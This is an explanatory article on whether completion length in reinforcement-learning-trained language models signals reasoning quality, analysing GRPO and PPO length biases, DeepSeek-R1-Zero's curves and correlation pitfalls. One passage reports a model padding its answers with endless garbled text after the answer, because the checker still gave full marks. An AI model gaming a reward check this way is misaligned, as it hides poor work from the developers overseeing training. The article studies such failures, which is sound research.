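# Completion length as a sign of reasoning quality in language models trained by reinforcement learning

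## What is completion length, and why is reasoning quality read from it?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its full reply to a prompt is a completion, and completion length is the number of tokens it contains, or the average over many completions. Models built for mathematics, programming and similar work usually write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before answering. On a hard problem, the trace can fill nearly the whole completion.

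Many such models get their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples answers to questions with known solutions, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the marks are used to update the model. The average completion length can rise or fall over a training run. Some researchers take longer completions as a sign of deeper thought, while others take shorter ones as a sign that only the essential steps remain.

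Length attracts this attention partly because counting tokens is easy and requires no answer key or human reader. It serves as a proxy for reasoning quality, which is harder to measure. The reward is also recorded during training without extra work, but it can be a poor guide. In *DAPO*, an openly published training recipe, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the final reward on the training questions often had little correlation with accuracy on validation questions. They watch length and validation accuracy together to judge whether a run is deteriorating.

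Published length curves use different measures. Some show the average, while *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) plots the median, which a few very long completions barely affect. *IterSynth* (2026), which trains a search agent that works over many turns, reports the average length per turn, which can stay flat even when the number of turns per task changes.

### One step of training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the usual reference point in this debate and a simple example of the training procedure. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions. The policy, which is the model regarded as a rule for choosing the next token, produced 16 answers to each question. These answers differ because the policy picks each token partly at random. An answer ends when the policy produces an end marker or reaches the generation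 cap, the largest number of tokens a completion may have.

A program then compared each final answer with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases, and gave a score. A second score of equal weight rewarded the correct layout. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns the scores into advantages, which express how much better or worse an answer did than the others in its group:

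$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and, as Yu and colleagues point out, the question contributes nothing to the update.

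The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a pointless aside in a correct answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, and a good idea in a wrong answer gets the same penalty as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

DeepSeek's reward for this model had no term for length, so the changes in length were a by-product of training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's arithmetic favours long wrong answers, which may explain part of the changes. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can later use them to compare the model at different stages.

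### Four meanings of "reasoning quality"

Suppose a model writes three completions to a prompt asking for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. In the first, it adds the numbers one by one. In the second, it pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, gets fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and multiplies 50 by 101. In the third, it just states the answer, 5,050.

All three give a **right answer**, which is all most benchmarks check. The usual statistic is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. DeepSeek-AI estimated it on competition mathematics by sampling 64 answers to each question and calculating the fraction that were right.

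Only the first two completions have **sound steps**, since the third has no steps to inspect. A checker that grades only the final answer cannot tell the difference, and it also gives full marks to a trace in which two mistakes cancel out. Judging the steps requires a person or another model to read the trace. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to compare two traces for the same problem and pick the one with stronger logic, clearer wording and fewer flaws.

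A trace has **no needless steps** if it is free of redundancy, meaning text that one could remove without changing the answer or its support. The long addition is many times longer than the pairing argument, but it has no needless steps because each sum depends on the one before it. So a trace without redundancy can still be long if it follows a slower plan.

Finally, there is **ability that carries over to harder problems**. If the question is changed to the sum of the numbers from 1 to a million, the pairing argument still works, but the long addition hits the generation cap and having memorized 5,050 doesn't help. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with a number puzzle in which the player must reach a target by arithmetic. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles with three or four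 numbers solved 74.27% of new puzzles of the same kind, but 47.78% of a harder set that always had four.

A token count measures none of these four directly. People infer them from it, and which one they have in mind often goes unstated.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve

The January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1-Zero did more than any other to make longer completions look like a sign of deeper reasoning. DeepSeek-AI trained a base model without giving it human-written solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, its pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Average completion length on the training questions also rose, until the model was writing "hundreds to thousands of tokens" per problem. The caption to the length curve says the model "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking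 time". The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), repeats the curve and the phrase "thinking time".

Two other findings supported this reading, besides length and accuracy rising together. First, DeepSeek-AI counted reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Second, accuracy improved most on the hardest problems, where extra thought should matter most. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 0.55 to 0.90, while the easier levels soon reached 0.90 to 0.95 and stayed there.

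Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The count of reflective words may rise partly because longer completions contain more words of every kind. Liu and colleagues tested the base model, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 MATH questions and found that it already used words like "Aha" and "wait". DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them more often, but they found that reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

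At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the generation cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both completion length and performance jumped. It attributes the jump to the new cap, which seems inconsistent with its statement elsewhere that the growth in length was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". The jump suggests that room to write mattered, but two explanations fit it equally well. The model may have used the extra room to think further, or it may have already been reaching good answers but running out of space before it could state them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, describes this second problem, in which a low cap cuts off valid reasoning, which then earns no reward.

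### Longer as deeper, shorter as more direct

The same survey states the common view after DeepSeek's report, that better reasoning often comes with longer responses because reflecting and rethinking add text. Yu and colleagues argue that longer completions also give the model more room to explore, so more complex behaviour appears among the samples and training can reinforce it. But they also found that length could stagnate or even fall for considerable periods of training, and that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words.

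Others have cited *DAPO* without repeating its caution. In March 2026 Mao and colleagues called response length "a strong correlate of reasoning ability" and cited *DAPO* for the claim. Their own runs, which compare ways of choosing training questions, only partly support it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method wrote longer answers than the same model trained on randomly chosen questions, and it scored higher on average across five mathematics benchmarks (63.13% against 59.31%). In another run, they permanently dropped each question once the model had fully solved it. Completions grew sharply longer late in that run, often approaching the length limit, but the average score was only 60.38%. Mao and colleagues attribute the sharp increase in length to the harder questions left in the pool.

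A more direct test comes from *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), which calls growing length the key characteristic of DeepSeek's success. When instruction-tuned models kept giving short, trivial answers to questions about images, the researchers added a reward for length. The answers became much longer, but benchmark accuracy stayed roughly the same. This is only one setup with small models, but the researchers deliberately increased length, whereas most of the other evidence only tracks length and accuracy during training. The result counts against the idea that length produces good reasoning by itself. It doesn't settle whether length that grows without a reward is a sign of good reasoning.

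Tang and colleagues take the opposite view in their July 2026 report on a trillion-parameter model trained in the manner of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They measure efficiency as the average token count of correct traces, and take a low count to mean that the model has found "a direct and optimal path to the answer". Counting only correct traces is sensible, since otherwise a model could look efficient by giving up early. But a low count alone doesn't show that the reasoning is direct, because a short trace may leave out steps that a reader would need. Tang and colleagues partly address this by judging comprehensibility separately. Because base models tend to answer briefly, the first stage of training encouraged longer completions, and compression came afterwards.

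Other papers also explain falling length favourably. In *Beyond Markovian* (2025), completions mostly shrank during training. The paper attributes this to the starting models' habits of self-evaluation and backtracking, which it says were largely stylistic and added redundant tokens. In another of its experiments, length fell and then rose, and the paper explains the rise favourably too, as the model joining up plausible strategies. *DARTS* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up training, describes its shorter completions in the early and middle stages as a cure for verbosity and the later growth as "continuous improvement in reasoning depth". In *IterSynth*, the average turn grew from about 1,425 tokens to between 1,560 and 1,580 by step 45, then stayed flat while accuracy kept improving. The paper interprets this as the output getting better instead of longer.

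So researchers have interpreted length curves as a good sign when they rise, fall, stay flat, or fall before rising. Any of these explanations may be correct for its own run. But if every pattern counts as a good sign, length carries little information by itself, and in most of these cases the evidence of improvement comes from the accuracy figures reported beside the length curve. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* is more reserved. Its median lengths fell during training, and it contrasts this with DeepSeek's account while noting Liu and colleagues' point that longer output does not imply better performance.

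### Three different comparisons

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Researchers can compare two answers that the same checkpoint gives to the same question, which differ in length only because of random sampling. They can also compare two checkpoints of one run, as the DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve does, but then the model has changed, and perhaps the mix of questions or the generation cap has too. Or they can compare different models. Tang and colleagues did this by counting tokens on problems that all five models in their comparison solved, and their own model used less than half as many as the others. Different models can differ in almost everything, including the base model, the training data, how they split text into tokens, and whether training included a length penalty, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer completions.

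These comparisons can point in opposite directions without contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets one question right 20% of the time at an early checkpoint. Its right answers average 400 tokens and its wrong ones 600, for an overall average of 560. At a late checkpoint it is right 70% of the time, and the averages are 2,000 tokens for right answers, 3,000 for wrong ones and 2,300 overall. Right answers are shorter than wrong ones at both checkpoints, but answers at the late checkpoint are about four times as long overall and far more often right. The same data therefore link accuracy to shorter answers within each checkpoint and to longer answers across the run.

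Keeping the question fixed matters too. DeepSeek-AI report that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Pooling answers to easy and hard questions can make long answers look worse because hard questions lead to both more text and more mistakes, even if extra text helped on every question.

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve is therefore not a reason to pick the longest of sixteen answers to a question. Similarly, if one model solves the same problems as another with half the tokens, training the wordier model to write shorter completions would not necessarily improve it, because it may need text that the other does not.

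## What changes completion length during training besides better reasoning?

Training can change completion length even when length is not part of the reward. The update formula, the rules for ending an answer and the maximum length allowed can all favour longer or shorter answers. Habits the model learns on hard questions also spread to easy ones. If right and wrong answers differ in length, the average can also change when the share of right answers does.

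### How GRPO weighs long and short answers

GRPO changes the model so as to increase a quantity called the objective, $J$. Each sampled answer contributes one term to it, $S_i$:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big),\qquad J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

$G$ is the number of answers sampled for a question, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and samples. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability the token had when the model wrote the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves further from a reference copy.

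The factor $1/n_i$ matters for length. It appears because GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the answers. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token in answer $i$ gets a weight of $A_i/n_i$, up to a factor shared by all the answers.

When the training update divides an answer's advantage by its length in tokens, it favors short right answers and long wrong ones, a bias that Liu and colleagues pointed out in March 2025. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, the update pushes each token of the short answer down by 1/100 and each token of the long one down by 1/1,000. If both answers are right and have an advantage of +1, the update pushes their tokens up by the same amounts, so the short answer gains more per token.

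Dividing by length weakens the update to a longer answer's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Without the division, the update would move this sum with strength $A_i$, as in the standard policy gradient. With the division, the strength is $A_i/n_i$, so the long wrong answer in the example in effect gets a tenth of the short one's penalty. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer also has more terms in the sum being divided. They are right about the value of the objective, to which an answer contributes $A_i$ whatever its length when every ratio is 1, but training follows the gradient.

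### The Dr. GRPO experiments

Liu and colleagues tested this with a modified GRPO that divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the scores. They called it Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on MATH questions with each method, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

Completion length at first rose with the reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Later, as the reward improved more slowly, completions kept getting longer under GRPO but grew less under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were also much shorter than the GRPO model's.

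A second experiment used Meta's Llama-3.2-3B with extra pretraining on mathematical text. Under GRPO, its accuracy and completion length rose together, much as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run could easily have concluded that the model was learning to reason at length, a misreading that Liu and colleagues warn against.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the length bias, because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once. The division by the standard deviation affects how much very easy and very hard questions count, which could also influence length. Length still rose under Dr. GRPO, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. It best explains the growth that continues when accuracy is barely improving.

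Removing the length bias seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model only on its wrong answers and another only on its right ones, then repeated both runs without the bias. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 34.95% to 33.18% with training on wrong answers and from 34.01% to 33.65% with training on right answers. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes Dr. GRPO's gradients as noisier.

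The bias also affects evidence that looks independent of GRPO. Several teams reproduced the growth in length with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method whose formula doesn't divide by answer length. But Liu and colleagues read the code of five popular open-source packages and found that all five divided by length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

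### Failure and length under PPO

Fatemi and colleagues derived a similar result for PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict, from an unfinished answer, the reward the finished answer will get. Call this prediction $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens, numbered 0 to $T-1$, and gets a reward $r$ only at the end. Each token changes the prediction by some amount:

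$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad \text{for } t < T-1, \qquad \delta_{T-1} = r - V(s_{T-1}) = R$$

The last term, $R$, is the gap between the actual reward and the final prediction. It is normally negative for a wrong answer and positive for a right one. PPO then computes the advantage of each token from the changes that follow it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

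The setting $\lambda$, often 0.95, controls how far back the credit or blame reaches. If the prediction hardly changes before the end, only $R$ matters. The last token then has an advantage of $R$, the one before it $\lambda R$, the one before that $\lambda^2 R$, and so on. For a long answer these add up to

$$R\,(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^{T-1}) = R\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda} \approx \frac{R}{1-\lambda}$$

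The total is about the same for any long answer. Averaging it over the $T$ tokens and changing the sign gives the loss, which training tries to reduce:

$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ is 20. A wrong answer with $R=-0.5$ has a loss of about 0.1 if it is 100 tokens long and 0.01 if it is 1,000. A right answer with $R=+1$ has a loss of about −0.2 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000. The loss is therefore lower for long wrong answers and for short right ones. When $\lambda = 1$, the main term is $-R$, which doesn't depend on length, but errors in the predictions add up over the answer, and training becomes slow or unstable.

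The full theorem allows the prediction to change by up to $\epsilon$ at each token, which adds an error of order $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$. As answers get longer, the main term shrinks but this error does not. For answers of many thousands of tokens, the theorem therefore guarantees the pattern only if the prediction changes very little from one token to the next.

The factor $1/T$ comes from averaging over the answer's own length. Liu and colleagues found this step in PPO software but not in PPO's formula, so the two accounts largely agree on the cause for PPO. For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues offer a separate argument about the token that ends an answer. The update makes this token more probable in a right answer, but in a wrong answer it makes this and every other token less probable, so the model is less likely to stop at that point. The argument holds with or without the division by length,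 so this effect may be one reason completions still grew under Dr. GRPO.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 was trained further with PPO on four problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions. The model had failed to solve these four even after extensive sampling. Completions grew longer as the loss fell, but every answer got the same reward of −0.5, so longer reasoning cannot have been earning higher rewards.

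Although repeated failure can lengthen answers under one training method, GRPO shortened them to fewer than 80 tokens on four OlympiadBench problems. When all the answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty still affects the model. Fatemi and colleagues think the answers became shorter because short answers incur a smaller penalty.

They also trained on problems that the model could sometimes solve. Three sets of four AIME problems had average success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. In every set, and with both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose while completions got shorter. They then trained two models with PPO on just eight MATH problems, and chose checkpoints that were short but still reasonably accurate:

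| Benchmark | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

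Fatemi and colleagues report that completions shrank by more than half for the smaller model and by 40% for the larger one, with accuracy preserved or improved. This is true of the averages, but the accuracy gain comes entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models, though the loss is small for such a large cut in length.

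They also claim more broadly that brevity and accuracy go together. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the averages were 529 and 1,107. These figures pool easy and hard questions, so part of the gap is probably due to difficulty.

This explanation of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero pattern reverses the usual order of cause and effect. Early failures make the model write more, some of the longer responses happen to reach a right answer, and training then reinforces them. For PPO, the results on unsolvable problems support the claim that failures make the model write more. But the extra text may still be useful under this explanation, since it helps the model find some of its right answers.

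### Why the same change can lengthen or shorten answers

The Ring-Zero report, by Tang and colleagues, seems to contradict Dr. GRPO. They tested changes to the training recipe one at a time on a 104-billion-parameter model. Completions grew much longer when they summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by answer length, but stayed about the same length when they divided by it, as GRPO does. They therefore used the sum in the first stage of training to encourage longer reasoning, then switched to dividing by length later to stop completions from growing without limit.

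Removing the division by each answer's length kept length down for Liu and colleagues but increased it for Tang and colleagues. Practical advice also conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends dividing by each answer's length if completions grow while accuracy stays flat. It describes the opposite rule as the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to remove, but Dr. GRPO removed the division that the guide recommends.

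Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, help to explain the conflict. Split the answers to a question into right and wrong ones. Let $\bar{T}_+$ and $\bar{T}_-$ be their average lengths, and let $\bar{\delta}_+$ and $\bar{\delta}_-$ be the average contributions of their tokens to the objective, leaving out the advantage. With scores of 0 and 1, the two rules give

$$J_{\text{all tokens}} \propto \bar{T}_+\,\bar{\delta}_+ - \bar{T}_-\,\bar{\delta}_- \qquad\qquad J_{\text{per answer}} \propto \bar{\delta}_+ - \bar{\delta}_-$$

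If all tokens count equally, longer answers have more influence on training. When wrong answers are three times as long as right ones, lowering the probability of wrong answers counts three times as much as raising the probability of right ones. Averaging within each answer first removes this imbalance, but then each token in a long answer counts less than each token in a short one.

The direction can flip, as an invented example shows. A model gives two right answers to a question, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. For simplicity, the example treats each answer as a single option whose probability rises or falls according to the update it gets.

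| Right answers (tokens) | Wrong answers (tokens) | Without division by length | With division by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | 100 and 1,000 | Average length falls | Average length rises |
| 100 and 1,000 | 400 and 400 | Average length rises | Average length falls |

Without the division, all four answers in the first row get equally strong pushes. The wrong answers average 550 tokens and the right ones 400, so probability moves towards shorter answers. With the division, the 100-token wrong answer gets by far the strongest push, so the model mostly learns to avoid the shortest answer and the average length rises. The effects reverse in the second row, where the right answers are longer on average. Probability moves towards longer answers without the division, but with it the shortest right answer is reinforced most strongly.

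The first row resembles what Liu and colleagues saw, where GRPO failed to discourage long wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when GRPO trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The second row may resemble the start of Ring-Zero's training, when a model that usually answers briefly could have succeeded more often when it wrote a longer answer. Tang and colleagues say that the undivided loss gives longer right answers a stronger signal, which fits this explanation, but confirming it would require separate length curves for right and wrong answers from the Ring-Zero ablation. The two projects also differed in model size, clipping and other settings, any of which could have contributed.

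In a third comparison, changing only the loss function reversed the trend in completion length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text with two methods. GRPO made its completions longer, while Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which uses a single probability ratio for the whole completion, made them steadily shorter.

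They explain that both methods average over an answer's tokens, which favours short right answers and long wrong ones. In GRPO the two effects roughly balance. GSPO clips entire answers, and with the usual settings it clips more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate the update and training favours shorter answers. When they cancelled the averaging by multiplying each answer's term by its length, completions grew faster and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was up to 6.9% higher than with GSPO. Removing the averaging also lengthened answers for Tang and colleagues.

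Neither counting all tokens equally nor averaging within each answer is clearly better for accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on two models and two sets of training questions. Averaged over six benchmarks, the best accuracies under the two rules differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Counting all tokens equally gave higher accuracy in three of the four comparisons, and averaging within each answer did in the fourth. The choice of rule can change length a lot, but it may have only a small effect on accuracy.

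### Stopping rules, room to write and what earns a reward

Completions can grow longer without containing more reasoning. Tang and colleagues compared two rules for the layout of an answer. The loose rule only required the model to mark off its reasoning, while the strict rule also required it to mark off its final answer and then stop. Under the loose rule, completions grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. They read the completions and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. This text didn't lower the reward, because a checker that finds the right answer and the required layout gives full marks whatever comes afterwards. The strict rule gave no credit to answers that failed to stop, and the problem disappeared.

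Tang and colleagues also compared generation caps of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the larger cap, completions were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only marginally higher. They conclude that the model uses whatever length the cap allows, on easy and hard questions alike. But when DeepSeek-R1-Zero's cap was raised at step 8,200, performance jumped along with length. A higher cap can evidently add useful reasoning, padding or both, and the length curve looks much the same in each case. Developers can also deliberately shorten completions by training under a short cap or adding a length penalty.

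The training questions also affect length. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that completion length collapsed when they trained with GSPO on ViRL39K, a varied set of science questions with charts and diagrams. When they kept the same method but added DAPO-MATH-17K, whose problems need more complex reasoning, completions grew longer. Training will favour longer answers if they succeed more often on the questions in the mix, and it may favour shorter ones on questions that a short answer can handle.

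GRPO doesn't always lengthen answers, and whether length rises or falls can depend on what is rewarded. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO taught a model that answers questions about sound to respond with almost no reasoning, and average length fell nearly to zero. The paper's own method scored the reasoning as well as the answer and included a length penalty. Length held steady with the penalty but grew sharply when it was removed.

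The type of prompt can affect completion length as much as the reward does. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models trained with an answer checker and models trained with a reward model, a network that scores how good a reply is. On 500 MATH questions, every trained model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466. Lengths changed more on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, where the base model averaged 668 tokens. The models trained with a checker averaged about 440, while those trained with a reward model averaged from 400 to 729, depending on how open-ended their training prompts were.

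Noise in the reward made little visible difference to completion length in one test. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compared training with clean rewards to training with noise added at a 10% rate, and median length fell along similar curves in both. According to the paper, this doesn't rule out an effect.

### Growth on questions the model can already solve

Tang and colleagues found that their model's answers kept growing throughout training even on simple questions it got right on its first attempt. If the model wrote more because it needed to, the length of these answers should have stayed about the same. The researchers call this growth "length inertia" and attribute it to the loss, which isn't divided by answer length and so gives longer answers more credit.

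That can't be the whole explanation, because Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, found the same growth with standard GRPO, which does divide by length. They collected questions for which every sampled answer was right at the start of training. All the advantages on such questions are zero, so GRPO has nothing to learn from, but the answers still became longer. The same thing happened when they trained the model to imitate written solutions, a method that uses no rewards.

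Wu and colleagues also saw answers grow longer on test questions, which the model never trained on, so that growth must have come from training on other questions. A question the model always solves at the start may still affect the update later if the model occasionally gets it wrong, but this can't explain the growth on test questions.

They think the habit of double-checking spreads from hard questions to easy ones because the same model answers both. They counted words that signal hesitation or checking, such as "however" and "wait", on questions the model always solved and on questions it solved less than 60% of the time. Both the counts and the length of the answers rose in each group, and the counts rose more on the hard questions. This explanation fits the evidence well, although the word counts only show that these increases happened together. Wu and colleagues later used the finding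 to cut length sharply by trimming unusually long answers to fully solved questions.

A large share of training questions may be exposed to this kind of spillover. Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question in two common training sets. Only 46.9% of the questions in one set and 27.1% in the other got a mix of right and wrong answers. The rest gave zero advantages because the eight answers were all right or all wrong. GRPO's reward signal comes only from the mixed questions, but what the model learns from them affects how it answers the others.

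Longer completions on questions the model already answered correctly every time are a useful warning sign, because the extra text cannot have improved the final answers. Some of the extra checking may help on hard problems, and the larger increase in length there is consistent with that.

### Which answers are growing?

Average completion length also doesn't show whether right or wrong answers are changing in length. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, measured the two separately while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers got only slightly longer, while wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer. Most of the growth therefore came from failed attempts, as expected from the analysis of GRPO's length bias.

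They also trained a version that learned only from its right answers, and its completions stayed about the same length. They conclude that completions grow longer because of how training spreads credit over tokens, and that people mistake this growth for a sign of learning to reason. The comparison supports the idea that learning from wrong answers drives the growth. But the version with steady length solved only 53.57% of the Countdown test puzzles, against 71.43% for GRPO, so the experiment can't show that the longer answers were useless. Wrong answers may both teach the model something useful and lengthen its completions.

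*Residual Advantage* (2026) reports an even wider split in a 4-billion-parameter model. Its correct answers grew longer but stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while its wrong answers grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the generation cap. The reward penalized length only in correct answers, so it did not discourage long wrong ones. Although this was a single run, it shows that the average length of all answers can be far from the typical length of either group.

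When the two groups differ this much, a change in accuracy can move the average by itself. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right and average 2,000 tokens, while the other 60% are wrong and average 6,000. The overall average is

$$0.4 \times 2{,}000 + 0.6 \times 6{,}000 = 4{,}400 \text{ tokens}$$

Later in training, 70% of the answers are right and average 2,400 tokens, and the 30% that are wrong average 6,600. The overall average is now

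$$0.7 \times 2{,}400 + 0.3 \times 6{,}600 = 3{,}660 \text{ tokens}$$

The average completion length fell by 740 tokens even though both right and wrong answers became longer. It fell because accuracy rose and right answers were shorter than wrong ones. If right answers had stayed at 2,000 tokens and wrong answers at 6,000, the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered the average from 4,400 to 3,200. The longer answers added 460 tokens back.

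It is also easy to mistake longer failed attempts for a change in the successful ones, because they raise the average length even when accuracy and the length of correct answers stay the same. Plotting the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately, alongside accuracy, is enough to tell these cases apart.

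## Are shorter answers to the same question more often right?

When a model answers the same question many times, its shorter answers tend to be right more often. Published correlations tend to make this difference look larger than it is, because many of them mix easy and hard questions or average away most of the variation between answers. The difference nearly disappears when researchers compare answers that follow the same plan.

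### What a correlation of −0.59 means

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, found that longer answers tended to be right less often, with an average correlation of −0.59 between token count and accuracy. They tested eight model settings: two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, plus Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each answered every question 25 times. The questions came from three high-school mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

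For each model setting and benchmark, the answers were sorted by length into five bins of equal size, and length was correlated with the share of right answers across the bins. Of the 32 correlations, 29 were negative. The three positive ones, all from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, were 0.50 on AIME 2025, 0.68 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.87 on HMMT 2025.

The effort setting changes only the prompt, so the same model can be compared at different levels. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B is 0.47 at low effort, −0.54 at medium and −0.91 at high. Perhaps the model often stops too early at low effort, so its longer answers do better, while at high effort the longest answers are mostly failed attempts. But longer answers don't always do better at low effort, since the smaller GPT-OSS-20B had correlations between −0.60 and −0.69 there.

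Correlating five averages can make a weak link look very strong. Suppose accuracy is 82% in the shortest bin, then 81%, 80%, 79% and 78%. If the bins are evenly spaced in length, the correlation is exactly −1, because accuracy falls by the same amount from each bin to the next, however small that amount is. Yet the shortest answers are right only four percentage points more often than the longest, and the correlation between an individual answer's bin and whether it is right is about −0.04.

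With only five points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation of 0.59 or stronger, positive or negative, about 29% of the time. Chance is still unlikely to explain 29 negative results out of 32.

Mixing questions causes a different problem, as this invented example shows:

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 1,000 tokens, 90% right | 2,000 tokens, 95% right |
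| Hard question | 8,000 tokens, 20% right | 12,000 tokens, 30% right |

Within each question, longer answers are more often right. But pooling all the answers and splitting them by length confounds length with difficulty. The shorter half contains only answers to the easy question and is 92.5% right, while the longer half is 25% right.

It is unclear how much this confounding affects Chen and colleagues' figures. They describe dividing the sampled answers into bins, which suggests that they pooled answers from different questions. But they also say they followed Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), who avoided the confounding in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by ranking five answers to each question by length and averaging the accuracy at each rank.

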